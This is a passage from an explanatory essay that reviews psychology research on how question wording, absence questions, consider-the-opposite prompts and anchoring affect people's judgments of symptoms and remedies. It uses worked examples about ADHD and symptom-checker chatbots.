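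A chatbot could discount the difficulty by explaining, correctly, that ordinary hours are hard for anyone to remember. This might keep someone with a rare symptom from drawing the wrong conclusion. But the election study suggests that people who discount the difficulty may then rely too much on the few examples they have found. If the symptom is constant, the chatbot would also be dismissing a valid warning.

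Another option is to show people counterexamples instead of asking them to think of some. In a 1996 experiment by Michaela Wänke and colleagues, people who read someone else's arguments found a long list more persuasive than a short one, while people who had to think of the arguments themselves found a short list more persuasive. A symptom checker with access to a user's earlier phone reports could therefore list their good hours, along with the total number of reports so that a long list doesn't mislead them.

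Researchers could test whether the number of counterexamples matters by asking different groups to recall zero, two or ten symptom-free occasions. They would record how hard each person found the task and compare people's symptom ratings with reports made at the time. They would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the groups asked for two and ten occasions, or about 400 per group if the difference is 0.2.

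## Comparing cases with and without the symptom

A reader who wonders whether they have ADHD could not tell from even an exact count of their lapses in concentration, because people without the disorder have lapses too. The reader would also need to know how much more often people with ADHD lose concentration. Asking when a symptom does not occur can therefore mean asking how many other people have the disorder without the symptom and how many have neither. People face a similar comparison across days when they try to work out whether a remedy helps.

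### From a symptom to a disorder

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 100 have a disorder. Of those 100, 80 are forgetful, but so are 540 of the other 900.

| | Forgetful | Not forgetful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No disorder | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 620 | 380 | 1,000 |

The contingency between the two is how much more often the symptom occurs when the disorder is present than when it is absent:

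contingency = P(symptom given disorder) − P(symptom given no disorder) = 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

Dividing the same two probabilities gives the likelihood ratio, 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33, which determines how much the symptom should change our estimate of the probability of the disorder. Before we know whether someone is forgetful, the odds that they have the disorder are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Multiplying by 1.33 makes the odds 1.33 to 9, so a symptom that 80% of patients have raises the probability only to about 13%. The table gives the same answer, since 80 of the 620 forgetful people have the disorder.

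The contingency alone can be misleading. Suppose another symptom affects 21% of people with the disorder and 1% of people without it. The contingency is again 0.20, but the likelihood ratio is 21, and 21 of every 30 people with this symptom (70%) have the disorder.

In the forgetfulness example, not having the symptom is stronger evidence than having it. Of the 380 people who are not forgetful, 20 have the disorder, or about 5%, so not being forgetful roughly halves the probability of the disorder.

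The five posts in Zhang and colleagues' experiment all described people with ADHD who had symptoms, which is the top left cell of such a table. The absence chatbot asked only about the user's own life, so it did not fill in the other cells. A symptom checker could provide some of the missing information by stating how common each symptom is among people without the disorder. How often the user has the symptom would still matter, because losing one's keys every day is presumably much rarer among healthy people than losing them once a month.

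### How people use the four cells

In 1963, the psychologist Jan Smedslund published two experiments on whether adults without statistical training understand correlation. Participants saw 100 cards, each with one letter for a symptom and another for a diagnosis, and judged whether symptom A was useful for diagnosing F. Smedslund concluded that if people reasoned statistically at all, they tended to rely only on the number of cases with both the symptom and the diagnosis.

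That conclusion entered the textbooks, but Vallée-Tourangeau, Hollingsworth and Murphy (1998), in *‘Attentional Bias’ in correlation judgments?*, argued that Smedslund's data did not support it. When they repeated the main experiment, participants clearly distinguished between sets of cases that had the same number of joint occurrences but different correlations, though they overestimated the number of joint occurrences in two of the five sets.

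The instructions may also have led Smedslund's participants to focus on joint occurrences. Beyth-Marom (1982) pointed out in *Perception of correlation reexamined* that Smedslund asked whether A was a symptom to pay attention to when deciding if a patient had F, which gave participants little reason to think about patients with neither. Beyth-Marom instead gave 273 volunteers a sentence reporting a "strong relationship" and asked which of five interpretations fitted it best. Only about one in eight chose the correct interpretation, which described a difference between two percentages. About a third of those who read about a symptom and a disease chose a narrow interpretation, such as "many had the symptom and the disease". Fewer than 6% did so when the sentence was about animals' skin color (light or dark) and the temperature (high or low).

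Beyth-Marom told some volunteers that the symptom and the disease could each exist or not exist. This made no significant difference, so mentioning absence did not lead people to use it. Asking directly for the comparison worked better. In *A rule analysis of judgments of covariation between events*, Shaklee and Tucker (1980) inferred which rule each person used from their pattern of right and wrong answers. According to figures they gave Beyth-Marom, 23% of people compared the two percentages when the question directed them to the cases in which one event occurred, and 42% did when the question asked how likely the event was under each of two conditions. More than half still used some other rule, even though a table gave them all the numbers.

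People assessing their own symptoms have no such table. In one of seven experiments in *Estimates of Contingency Between Two Dichotomous Variables* (Arkes and Harkness, 1983), participants who did not have to remember anything used fairly complex rules. When the task demanded more memory, the most common strategy was to judge by how often the two events occurred together. People also greatly overestimated how often very rare combinations had occurred. Both findings suggest that someone relying on memory could see a link between a symptom and a disorder, or a remedy and a good day, because of a few striking coincidences.

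Part of the problem is that people think cases where both events occur matter more than other cases. *Judgment of Covariation* (Mata, 2016) describes studies by Jennifer Crocker in 1982 and Edward Wasserman and colleagues in 1990 that asked people how important each of the four kinds of case was for judging whether two events are related. In both studies, people ranked cases where both events occur first and cases where neither occurs last. Even the participants in Wasserman's study who considered all four kinds equally important gave more weight to cases where both events occur when they made their judgments, so correcting the stated belief may not correct the judgment.

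People's expectations can override what the cases show. In 1967, Loren and Jean Chapman showed people 45 drawings, each paired at random with statements about the symptoms of the patient who had supposedly made it. Participants reported that suspicious patients drew unusual eyes, a link that clinicians also claimed to see. Participants tended to report such links even when the drawings and symptoms went together less often than expected by chance. Someone reading about ADHD who already thinks losing things is a sign of the disorder may similarly find support in almost any set of cases.

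### What a counterfactual question measures

Counterfactual questions can make people take the cases without a cause into account, but they ask for a different quantity. According to a theory by the psychologist Patricia Cheng, people judging a cause try to estimate its power, the probability that it would produce the effect in someone who would not otherwise have it. For a cause that makes the effect more likely, and that works independently of other causes,

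causal power = contingency / (1 − P(effect given no cause)).

If the disorder causes forgetfulness in the invented example, its power is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50. Sixty percent of people would be forgetful even without the disorder, so it can cause forgetfulness only in the remaining 40%. It does so in half of them, which brings the total to 80%.

A strict counterfactual question asks for this number directly: "Imagine 100 people who have neither the disorder nor the symptom. How many would be forgetful if they had the disorder?" The correct answer is 50. Most earlier studies used ordinary causal questions and did not support Cheng's theory. Buehner, Cheng and Clifford (2003) used a counterfactual question and found that people's answers matched causal power. They argued that the wording made people consider how often the effect occurs without the cause.

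Their question also asked for a number of cases out of a total, which can itself make people pay more attention to how common something is. Collins and Shanks tried to separate the two influences in 2006, and concluded that whether people's judgments fit the theory depends on the type of question. Whichever part of the wording matters most, a counterfactual answer is a poor guide to diagnosis. Forgetful people in the example have a 13% chance of having the disorder, and someone who mistook the causal power of 50% for that chance would worry far too much.

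Other changes in a question's wording also affect people's judgments. In *Effects of question formats on causal judgments and model evaluation* (Shou and Smithson, 2015), 73 American adults looked at invented results on whether a protein switched a gene on or off. Each person judged how likely it was that the protein was responsible, how strong the relationship was, and how many of 100 genes would change if exposed to it. Both the average rating and the amount of disagreement depended on which question people were answering, although the evidence was the same.

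### When a useless remedy seems to work

Suppose the ADHD reader takes a supplement on 20 of 32 workdays and concentrates well on 15 of those 20. On the 12 days without it, the reader concentrates well on 9. The rate is 75% in both cases, so the contingency is zero. But the reader remembers 15 good days with the supplement, more than any other combination, and could easily conclude that it works.

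*Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes such errors as beliefs that unrelated events are causally connected. It compares these errors to optical illusions, which can affect anyone under the right conditions. *Reducing the causal illusion* links these errors to the use of treatments without scientific support, such as homeopathy.

Asking this reader when they concentrate well would not help, and might strengthen the illusion. They would recall up to 24 good days, 15 of them with the supplement. The reader needs to think about the days without the supplement, both good and bad. When someone is judging a remedy, a designer should ask about times without the remedy rather than times without the symptom.

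Camara and Livesey (2023), in *Question Framing Modulates the Cause Density and Effect Density Biases*, asked 270 psychology students to judge from 48 medical records whether a fictitious drug helped patients recover. The drug was useless in every group, but the researchers varied how many patients took it and how many recovered. The illusion was strongest, and the drug's ratings highest, when both treatment and recovery were common, as in the group where 27 of 36 treated patients and 9 of 12 untreated patients recovered. When few patients took the drug, the recovery rate did not significantly affect the ratings.

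They also describe an experiment by Fernando Blanco and colleagues that shows how little weight people give to untreated patients. Two groups each saw 16 treated patients who recovered and 16 untreated patients who did not. One group also saw 64 treated patients who did not recover and 4 untreated patients who did. The other also saw 64 untreated patients who recovered and 4 treated patients who did not. The drug made no difference in either set of cases, but the second group rated it higher, apparently because people gave less weight to recoveries without the drug than to failures with it.

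Camara and Livesey tested whether a different question would help. They asked how effective the drug was for recovery, and also to what extent recovery was due to the drug. The second question starts from the recovery, which might remind people of its other possible causes. It lowered average ratings, but only among students who had learned by predicting recovery from treatment. It also made students' ratings less biased by how common recovery was, but more biased by how common treatment was.

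Teaching people to look for untreated cases has had better results. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia et al., 2013), adolescents at a workshop tried a bogus miracle product and came to believe it had improved their physical and mental abilities. The researchers then revealed the trick and taught them how to test whether one thing causes another, including why they needed to know what happens without the supposed cause.

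Afterward, the adolescents decided which of a series of imaginary patients should receive a drug and saw who recovered. Those who had attended the workshop were less likely than a control group to conclude that a useless drug worked. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports that both groups accurately judged a drug that did work. Together, these results are better evidence of debiasing than the first alone, because training that only made people more skeptical should also have lowered their ratings of the effective drug.

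The trained adolescents gave the drug to fewer patients, so they saw more recoveries without it, and this seemed to explain part of the improvement. The ADHD reader could also collect cases without the supplement by tossing a coin each morning to decide whether to take it and recording their concentration every day. This would give them evidence they could not get from memory.

*A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* raises the concern that the workshop and the test were so similar that the adolescents may not have learned anything they could use elsewhere. The researchers later adapted the training for undergraduates. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* reports that the training also protected them against new illusions, including in tasks where they could only observe cases, not choose who received the drug.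 These programs taught several things at once, so we cannot credit their success entirely to attention to untreated cases.

Telling people that a comparison is fair does not seem enough to make them use it. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients*, explaining that patients had been randomly assigned to treatment or no treatment did not reduce the illusion.

### When it is reasonable to neglect absences

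Giving more weight to cases with both the symptom and the disorder can be reasonable. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) argue in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment* that people usually want to know whether two things are related at all, and that rare combinations are more informative for this purpose than common ones. If a symptom and a disorder are both rare, meeting one person with both would be a surprising coincidence if the two were unrelated, but meeting someone with neither would be unsurprising whether or not they were related.

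The strength of this evidence is the probability of seeing such a person if the two are related, divided by the probability if they are not. The left column of results below uses McKenzie and Mikkelsen's example, in which each of the two affects 10% of people and the suspected correlation is 0.5. The right column applies their method to the forgetfulness table, where the correlation is about 0.12, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

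| One new person has | Both are rare | Forgetfulness example |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom and disorder | 5.5 to 1 for a link | 1.29 to 1 for |
| Symptom only | 2 to 1 against | 1.03 to 1 against |
| Disorder only | 2 to 1 against | 1.9 to 1 against |
| Neither | 1.06 to 1 for | 1.05 to 1 for |

When two features are both rare, a person with both is by far the best evidence of a link between them, and a person with neither is almost worthless as evidence. People rank the two cases in the same order. If they are applying a sensible rule, their preferences should change when absence is rare. McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested this with 160 students, who first learned how common an unfamiliar gene variant and a personality trait were. When each was present in 10% of people, 16% of students thought a person with neither was stronger evidence of a link than a person with both. When each was present in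 90%, 39% of students thought so.

Most students therefore still preferred the case where both features were present, even when it was the weaker evidence. Students adapted better when the material was familiar. In a second experiment with 306 students, some judged whether pupils' emotional health was related to dropping out of school. Most chose the emotionally disturbed dropout as the best evidence of a link, even when the records described that pupil as not emotionally healthy and not a graduate. Students who judged abstract genotypes and personality types usually chose whichever case had two "yes" labels.

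McKenzie and Mikkelsen warn that teaching people to treat all four cells alike could make their judgments worse when the symptom and the disease are both rare. A clinic investigating whether a rare rash is a sign of a rare infection would learn little from listing healthy people with clear skin.

The defense is weaker for common symptoms. In the forgetfulness example, the most informative person is someone who has the disorder but is not forgetful, and anyone who looks only for people with both the symptom and the disorder will miss that case. A person with neither is better evidence of a link than a person with both only if the percentages of people with the symptom and with the disorder add up to more than 100. For a disorder that affects 10% of people, the symptom would have to affect more than 90%, as occasional lapses of attention probably do.

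The defense also concerns whether a symptom and a disorder are related, and the ADHD reader already knows that they are. The reader wants to know whether their own lapses mean that they have ADHD, and the answer depends heavily on how many people without ADHD have similar lapses. Suppose someone knows that 80% of people with the disorder in the example are forgetful but assumes that only 5% of other people are. They would put a forgetful person's chance of having the disorder at 64%, about five times the true figure of 13%.

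## Giving reasons why a belief may be wrong

A consider-the-opposite prompt might help where an absence question would not, such as when a reader counts their lapses correctly but assumes that healthy people hardly ever have them. If a chatbot asks, "Why might you be wrong to think you have ADHD?", the reader can answer that most people forget things too. Experiments since 1980 suggest that looking for such reasons can reduce bias when trying to be fair does not. It is less clear that the reasons themselves reduce the bias, and few of the experiments checked whether judgments became more accurate.

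### Why asking for fairness is not enough

The best-known test uses a task that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper devised in 1979. As *Evaluating ‘Pros’ And ‘Cons’* (1998) describes it, supporters and opponents of capital punishment evaluated two invented studies. One concluded that capital punishment deterred serious crime and the other that it did not. Supporters found the first study more convincing, and opponents the second. Both groups read the same evidence, yet their opinions ended up further apart.

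In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared two ways of correcting bias in how people judge studies. They asked some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite. A parallel experiment dealt with first impressions of personality, which people tend to test in ways that favor the impression. For example, someone who thinks a new colleague is outgoing might ask what the colleague enjoys about parties, which even a shy person could answer.

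Lord and colleagues ran two experiments with 150 participants in total. Besides giving explicit instructions, they tried materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than asking participants to be fair did. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, summarize the result for fairness requests more bluntly, saying that warning people about bias and telling them to be unbiased did not reduce it.

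Asking people to be fair probably failed because they thought they already were. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment reads that murder rates were no lower in states that had it than in neighboring states that didn't. The supporter objects that neighboring states differ in many ways. This criticism is reasonable, and trying harder to be fair will not make it seem less so. But if the supporter imagines the same comparison showing lower murder rates in the states with capital punishment, they may realize that they would have praised the researchers for choosing similar states.

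Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, because the request for fairness made what the researchers wanted more obvious. A similar question for the ADHD reader would be, "Would you have counted this as a symptom if the posts had said everyone does it?" This would test how the reader interprets a lapse, whereas an absence question tests how many lapses they remember.

Stronger pressure to be accurate may reduce bias when a polite request does not. Hirt and Markman describe a 1995 experiment by Robert Schuette and Russell Fazio, who told people they would have to justify their judgments to others and that the researchers would compare those judgments with experts' judgments. These people did not favor evidence that supported their views.

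The original task may also exaggerate how much evidence polarizes people. Guess and Coppock (2020) tested how information affects opinions on several issues, including capital punishment and the minimum wage. After adjustment for earlier opinions and other characteristics, evidence for raising the minimum wage increased support by about 0.6 points among both moderates and people with extreme views. Evidence against a raise reduced support by 0.58 points among moderates and by 0.29 points among people with extreme views, though the second estimate is less certain. On average, even people with extreme views did not move away from the evidence. People can still judge unwelcome evidence too harshly while moving toward it, so considering the opposite may be useful even where opinions do not polarize.

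### Reasons for and against an answer

Unlike opinions on capital punishment, answers to general-knowledge questions can be marked right or wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome. People chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%. Overconfidence is the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers. Someone who is 80% sure on average but gets 70% right is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

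In the first experiment, 68 people answered ten questions normally. Before answering another ten, they listed every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers. In the second experiment, people chose an answer and then, depending on their group, wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. The researchers compared each group's results with its own results on ordinary questions.

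Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a measure of overconfidence, so the researchers also measured calibration error, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the proportion of correct answers at each level of confidence. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

| What people wrote | Overconfidence, ordinary questions | Overconfidence, with reasons | Calibration error, ordinary questions | Calibration error, with reasons |
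|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against | 9.1 points | 2.8 points | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| One supporting reason | 9.8 | 9.4 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason | 7.4 | 5.2 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One of each | 6.7 | 5.7 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Listing all the reasons reduced overconfidence by 6.3 points. Lower confidence accounted for 2.3 of those points and more correct answers for 4.0, although the gain in correct answers was not significant on its own. Everyone answered the ordinary questions first, so practice might have helped, but the second experiment found no sign that people improved with practice.

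The second experiment is weaker evidence than its usual interpretation suggests. Psychologists often cite it as showing that reasons against an answer help and reasons for it do not. Koriat and colleagues explain that people already think of supporting reasons, so asking for one adds nothing. However, writing one contradicting reason significantly improved calibration but did not significantly reduce overconfidence. Writing one supporting and one contradicting reason improved calibration by the same 0.006, but not significantly.

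As with the chatbots, the groups need a direct comparison. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the advantage of giving a contradicting reason over a supporting one is about 0.7 standard errors for overconfidence and 0.6 for calibration, which could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also argued that effort could not explain the results, because writing a supporting reason takes effort too and writing two reasons takes more. This counts against the switch account, on which any careful thinking should help, but the imprecision weakens this argument as well. They advised working harder specifically on finding contradicting reasons. People found this difficult, and 11 of the 66 asked for a contradicting reason wrote only or mostly supporting ones. If a chatbot asks users why they might be wrong, some will probably explain why they are right.

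### Explaining the opposite of a discredited finding

Psychologists have also tried using such prompts to reduce belief perseverance, in which a belief outlasts the evidence for it. In experiments that Craig Anderson and colleagues began publishing in 1980, people read case histories suggesting either that firefighters who take risks are better at their jobs or that they are worse. After learning that the cases were fictitious, people did not fully return to their earlier opinions.

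In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) attribute belief perseverance to the explanations people build around a claim. Someone who reads cases suggesting that risk-takers make good firefighters may think, "Of course, they run into burning buildings." That explanation still seems true after the cases turn out to be false. Similarly, someone who reads a post and links a missed deadline to ADHD may keep that explanation after learning that the writer made the post up.

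In 1982, Anderson found that asking people to explain why the opposite relationship might be true, a technique called counter-explanation, reduced belief perseverance. Asking people to explain both possible relationships before they saw any cases also reduced it. The second method is less practical for symptoms, because the reader would have to prepare for every post before opening the app.

### New content, averaging or uncertainty

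Counter-explanation could work in at least three ways. It might bring new possibilities or evidence to mind. It might leave people with two conflicting explanations, so they choose an answer halfway between them. Or it might confuse people so much that they choose the middle of the scale.

Averaging and confusion can reduce bias without any better reasoning, since a milder answer is more accurate for anyone who was exaggerating.

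Hirt and Markman separated these accounts by giving people more than two outcomes to explain. In their first study, 307 students read about two firefighters whose cases showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students explained why one possibility might be true (a positive, negative or nonexistent relationship), others explained two, and a control group explained none. Students then rated the relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning no relationship.

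Students who explained only a negative relationship averaged 5.87, those who explained the lack of one averaged 8.10, and those who explained a positive one averaged 10.12. The table shows what averaging these figures would predict for students who explained two possibilities, and combines both orders of explanation.

| Relationships explained | If students averaged | If students chose the middle | Actual rating |
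|---|---|---|---|
| Negative and none | 6.99 | 7 | 8.35 |
| Positive and none | 9.11 | 7 | 8.48 |
| Positive and negative | 8.00 | 7 | 8.81 |

All three ratings were close to the control group's 8.24, a pattern that neither averaging nor choosing the middle would predict. Students who explained two possibilities were as confident in their ratings as the others, and a similar share hedged when justifying them (27%, compared with 23% of those who explained one). Hirt and Markman concluded that the second explanation made students realize the matter was less predictable than they had thought, so they imagined further possibilities.

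The control group is a reasonable standard here, but it isn't the truth. Judged only by the cases they had read, students should have answered 7. A confused student who ticked the middle of the scale would have been right by accident, while the supposedly debiased groups were all too high. (Students may also have drawn on what they already believed about firefighters, since the question asked for their own view.)

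The results of the second study don't fit the content account well. Students explained why one team might win an upcoming fictional football game, and some then explained a second result. For some of these students, the second result was another win by the same team with a different margin. They still remembered more facts favoring that team than the control group did, but their predictions no longer favored it.

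People may therefore make less biased predictions without remembering a more balanced set of facts, even though balancing memories is the main reason for asking an absence question. They could still have thought of something new, such as how close the game might be. The result might also help explain why Zhang and colleagues' evidence chatbot did not make the bias worse when it asked for details of lapses.

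### When the alternative is implausible

In the third study, 115 baseball fans estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would win their seven-team division in 1993. Most first explained why the Expos might win, and some of them then explained why another team might. The Florida Marlins were a new team that hardly anyone expected to do well.

| Teams explained | Estimated chance of an Expos win |
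|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos only | 69% |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a win by any plausible rival removed most or all of the effect of explaining an Expos win, but explaining a win by the Marlins, an implausible winner, did not. Fans who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher than fans who explained only an Expos win, even though nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it. The higher ranking supports the idea that a second explanation leads people to consider other possibilities too.

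The groups had only about 19 fans each, so the study cannot show that the plausible rivals worked equally well. The evidence that the Marlins group differed from the others is stronger, because Hirt and Markman compared them directly and found significant differences. Thinking of reasons for an implausible outcome is hard, and the difficulty itself might have reassured fans that the Expos would win.

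The ADHD reader can usually find plausible answers to "What besides ADHD could explain this?", such as stress or a noisy office, but may find none to "Why might you hardly ever lose concentration?" That difficulty could protect people with severe symptoms, who would find the opposite implausible and keep their ratings. But the protection depends on what seems plausible to the user, and someone who has just read five persuasive posts may dismiss an ordinary explanation that is correct.

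### Becoming less sure of everything

Uncertainty may play a larger part when people judge their confidence in their own answers. Koriat and colleagues analyzed the reasons people had listed and found that confidence rose with the combined strength of the reasons for the chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56). Confidence was unrelated to the strength of the reasons against that answer (0.00) or for the other one (0.03).

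The researchers suggested that having to give contradicting reasons made people less confident in general, but that their confidence in each answer still depended on the reasons supporting it. A general drop in confidence improves calibration when people are overconfident but worsens it when they are not. For example, someone who is 90% sure and right 90% of the time becomes less well calibrated by saying 80%.

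Axt and To suggest two mechanisms, greater uncertainty and less use of the simulation heuristic, but Hirt and Markman's results fit neither. Giving a second explanation did not make students less confident, and Hirt and Markman believe that it led them to imagine more outcomes and judge by how easily they could imagine them. The mechanism may depend on the task.

*Known Unknowns* (2015) contrasts two explanations of overconfidence. The usual one is that people give too much weight to the known evidence for their answer, and the alternative is that they neglect evidence they don't have. The ADHD reader could make both mistakes by dwelling on remembered lapses and forgetting that they don't know how often their friends lose concentration. Asking "What would you need to know to be sure?" would address the second mistake without requiring the reader to argue against themselves.

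### Writing arguments, reading them or learning about the bias

Siebert and Siebert used the firefighter example again to compare counter-explanation with two alternatives. They asked 366 people to rate the relationship between risk-taking and being a good firefighter from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, then showed them a made-up account of research in which risk-takers were better firefighters. After being told that the account was invented, 251 people still rated the relationship more positively than they had at the start. The main analysis covers only those 251 people.

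One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite view. A "counter-speech" group read three such arguments. An "awareness training" group read a short explanation of belief perseverance with an example and a warning. The control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

| Group | Opinion at the start | After the retraction | After the remedy | Remaining shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
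| Control | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 1.19 |
| Wrote arguments | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 | 0.78 |
| Read arguments | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 | −0.12 |
| Learned about the bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 | 0.76 |

Writing arguments removed only about a third of the shift. Hirt and Markman found complete correction, but they were correcting the effect of an explanation task, not a false report. The difference from the control group was 0.41 points (95% interval 0.08 to 0.75). The p-value of 0.017 was right at the threshold the researchers had set to allow for testing three remedies. They also checked the size of the effect while still collecting data, which makes a chance finding more likely.

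Training people about the bias worked as well as having them write arguments, which is surprising because general requests to be fair had failed. The training may have worked better than those requests because it described the specific mistake. During the training, people were also told that the invented research should not influence their opinion, so some may have given the answer the researchers seemed to want.

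Reading arguments had by far the largest effect, perhaps because some people could not think of good arguments themselves or did not try. But three good arguments against a view can also persuade someone whose view was right. The analysis left out people who showed no belief perseverance, so it cannot show how the arguments would have affected them.

Even among those included, the arguments may have overcorrected people's beliefs. The full sample started at 4.26 and the selected people at about 4.0. Selecting people whose ratings rose favors those who happened to score low the first time, so their true starting opinion was probably somewhat higher than 4.0. In that case, the group that read arguments ended up further below its starting point than the table shows. A symptom checker that gave every user three reasons why they might not have ADHD would carry the same risk, with more serious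 consequences. As Siebert and Siebert point out, most participants probably had little interest in firefighters' attitudes to risk, so the results may not apply to beliefs that matter more to people, such as those about their health.

### Looking for objections and finding the truth

Even when people search for evidence in a less biased way, they may not reach a better conclusion. *Factors That Affect Confirmation Bias and Success in a Hypothesis Testing Task* describes an experiment in which people tried to discover the rules governing sequences of playing cards. Those told to disprove their own hypotheses played fewer cards intended to confirm them, but did not discover significantly more rules than a control group. People did discover significantly more rules than the control group when they were told both to come up with several hypotheses and to disprove them, or when they worked with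 a partner whose job was to try to prove them wrong.

Training can improve decisions as well as searches. Sellier et al. (2019) tested a training game on students who later worked on a business case. Trained students made better decisions, apparently because they searched less for evidence confirming their first idea. The game gave them practice and personal feedback on their biases, which is much more than a single question can provide.

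## Giving reasons why a number may be wrong

A symptom rating is a number, and considering a number can pull people's own estimates toward it, an effect called anchoring. For example, someone who had just read the exaggerated post with the 70% figure would probably give a higher estimate of how common ADHD is, even if they didn't believe the post. Giving reasons why such a number may be wrong often weakens this effect. But the reasons seem to move the estimate in whichever direction they support, so they make it more accurate only if it was wrong in the opposite direction.

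### Why a useless number sticks

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed. People who saw 65 then estimated 45% on average, and those who saw 10 estimated 25%. In later experiments, neither offering a prize for the best estimate nor warning people about the bias and its direction reduced anchoring.

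Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, explain these failures with the selective accessibility model. Suppose a questionnaire asks the ADHD reader, "Do you lose concentration more or less than ten times a day?" The reader first tests whether ten could be right by looking for memories that fit, such as a morning full of interruptions. Those memories are still fresh when the reader has to name a number, so the answer ends up too close to ten. The posts may cause the same one-sided recall, but here a number triggers it. Trying harder doesn't help because the reader is still relying on one-sided evidence.

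Some direct evidence supports this account. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe an experiment in which people judged whether Germany's average annual temperature was above or below either 5°C or 20°C. Those who had considered 5°C then recognized words such as "cold" and "snow" faster, while those who had considered 20°C recognized words such as "hot" and "sun" faster.

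If the model is right, the remedy is to bring the neglected facts to mind by asking what speaks against the number.

### Pricing a used car

Mussweiler and colleagues tested this remedy on 60 car mechanics and dealers in Germany, all with more than five years' experience. An experimenter posing as a customer drove up in a ten-year-old Opel with a small dent and asked whether it was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for about 5,000, then asked whether that was too high or too low. Half the experts then gave their own estimate. He first told the other half that a friend considered the price too high (or too low), and asked them for reasons against that price.

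| Price the customer suggested | Average estimate, no arguments | Average estimate, after arguments against |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Gap | 1,043 | 347 |

The arguments reduced the gap by two thirds, even though the experts had the car in front of them. The reduction was significant, but its size is uncertain because each group had only 15 people. Among experts who had heard the high price, those who gave more arguments against it tended to make lower estimates, though the correlation (−0.39) fell just short of significance. In contrast, having to list ten thoughts was reported to backfire among students, but the experts, unlike the students, could stop whenever they liked.

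Politeness might also explain the result. A mechanic may not want to insult a customer by calling his car nearly worthless, and being asked for objections gives him permission to be blunt. Mussweiler and colleagues reply that the arguments also raised estimates after the low price, where a higher figure would offend nobody. But that rise was only 263 marks, or about 1.1 standard errors by a rough calculation from their statistics, so it could easily be chance. The prompt also included the friend's opinion, which the other experts never heard, and that opinion may account for some of the correction.

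A smaller gap does not show that the estimates became more accurate. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 marks if bought from one. The arguments brought the low estimates closer to both figures. They lowered the high estimates from 263 marks above the selling price to 170 below it, which was slightly closer, but this also moved them further from the buying price, from 937 marks below it to 1,370 below.

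### Arguments push in their own direction

In their second study, Mussweiler and colleagues asked 31 students to forecast two events in German politics, including whether Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next election. The students first said whether the probability was above or below a given number, either 20% or 80%. The instructions stressed that a random process had chosen these numbers, so politeness is an unlikely explanation for any shift toward them. Some students then listed three arguments that the event would happen, others listed three that it would not, and the rest listed none. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations above or below the average.

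| Arguments listed | After 80% | After 20% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | −0.39 | 0.76 |
| That it would happen | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.77 |
| That it would not | −0.26 | −0.67 | 0.41 |

In the election study, arguments raised or lowered students' estimates by about half a standard deviation, whichever number they had seen. The anchoring gap did not change significantly, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate change. Everyone in a group argued in the same direction, and their estimates moved together. The gap narrowed in the car study because the experimenter had experts argue for a lower price if they had heard a high one and vice versa, which moved their estimates toward each other.

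An absence question resembles the election study in that it asks every user for evidence that points to a lower rating, whether their first rating was too high or too low. If the rating falls, the new one is more accurate only if the first was too high by more than half the drop. Mussweiler and colleagues themselves warn that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment, because people may correct for an influence that never affected them.

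### Reasons that repeat what people already think

Chapman and Johnson found the same benefit from giving opposing reasons, but not the same effect from giving supporting ones. In the spring of 1993, they asked 172 students how likely it was that the United States would send troops to the former Yugoslavia within a year. The students first compared the probability with 30% or 70%. Some then wrote a reason supporting that number, and others wrote a reason against it.

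| Reason written | Estimate after 70% | Estimate after 30% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 29.5% | 24.0 points |
| Agreeing with the number | 46.0% | 28.8% | 17.2 |
| Against the number | 41.5% | 35.3% | 6.2 |

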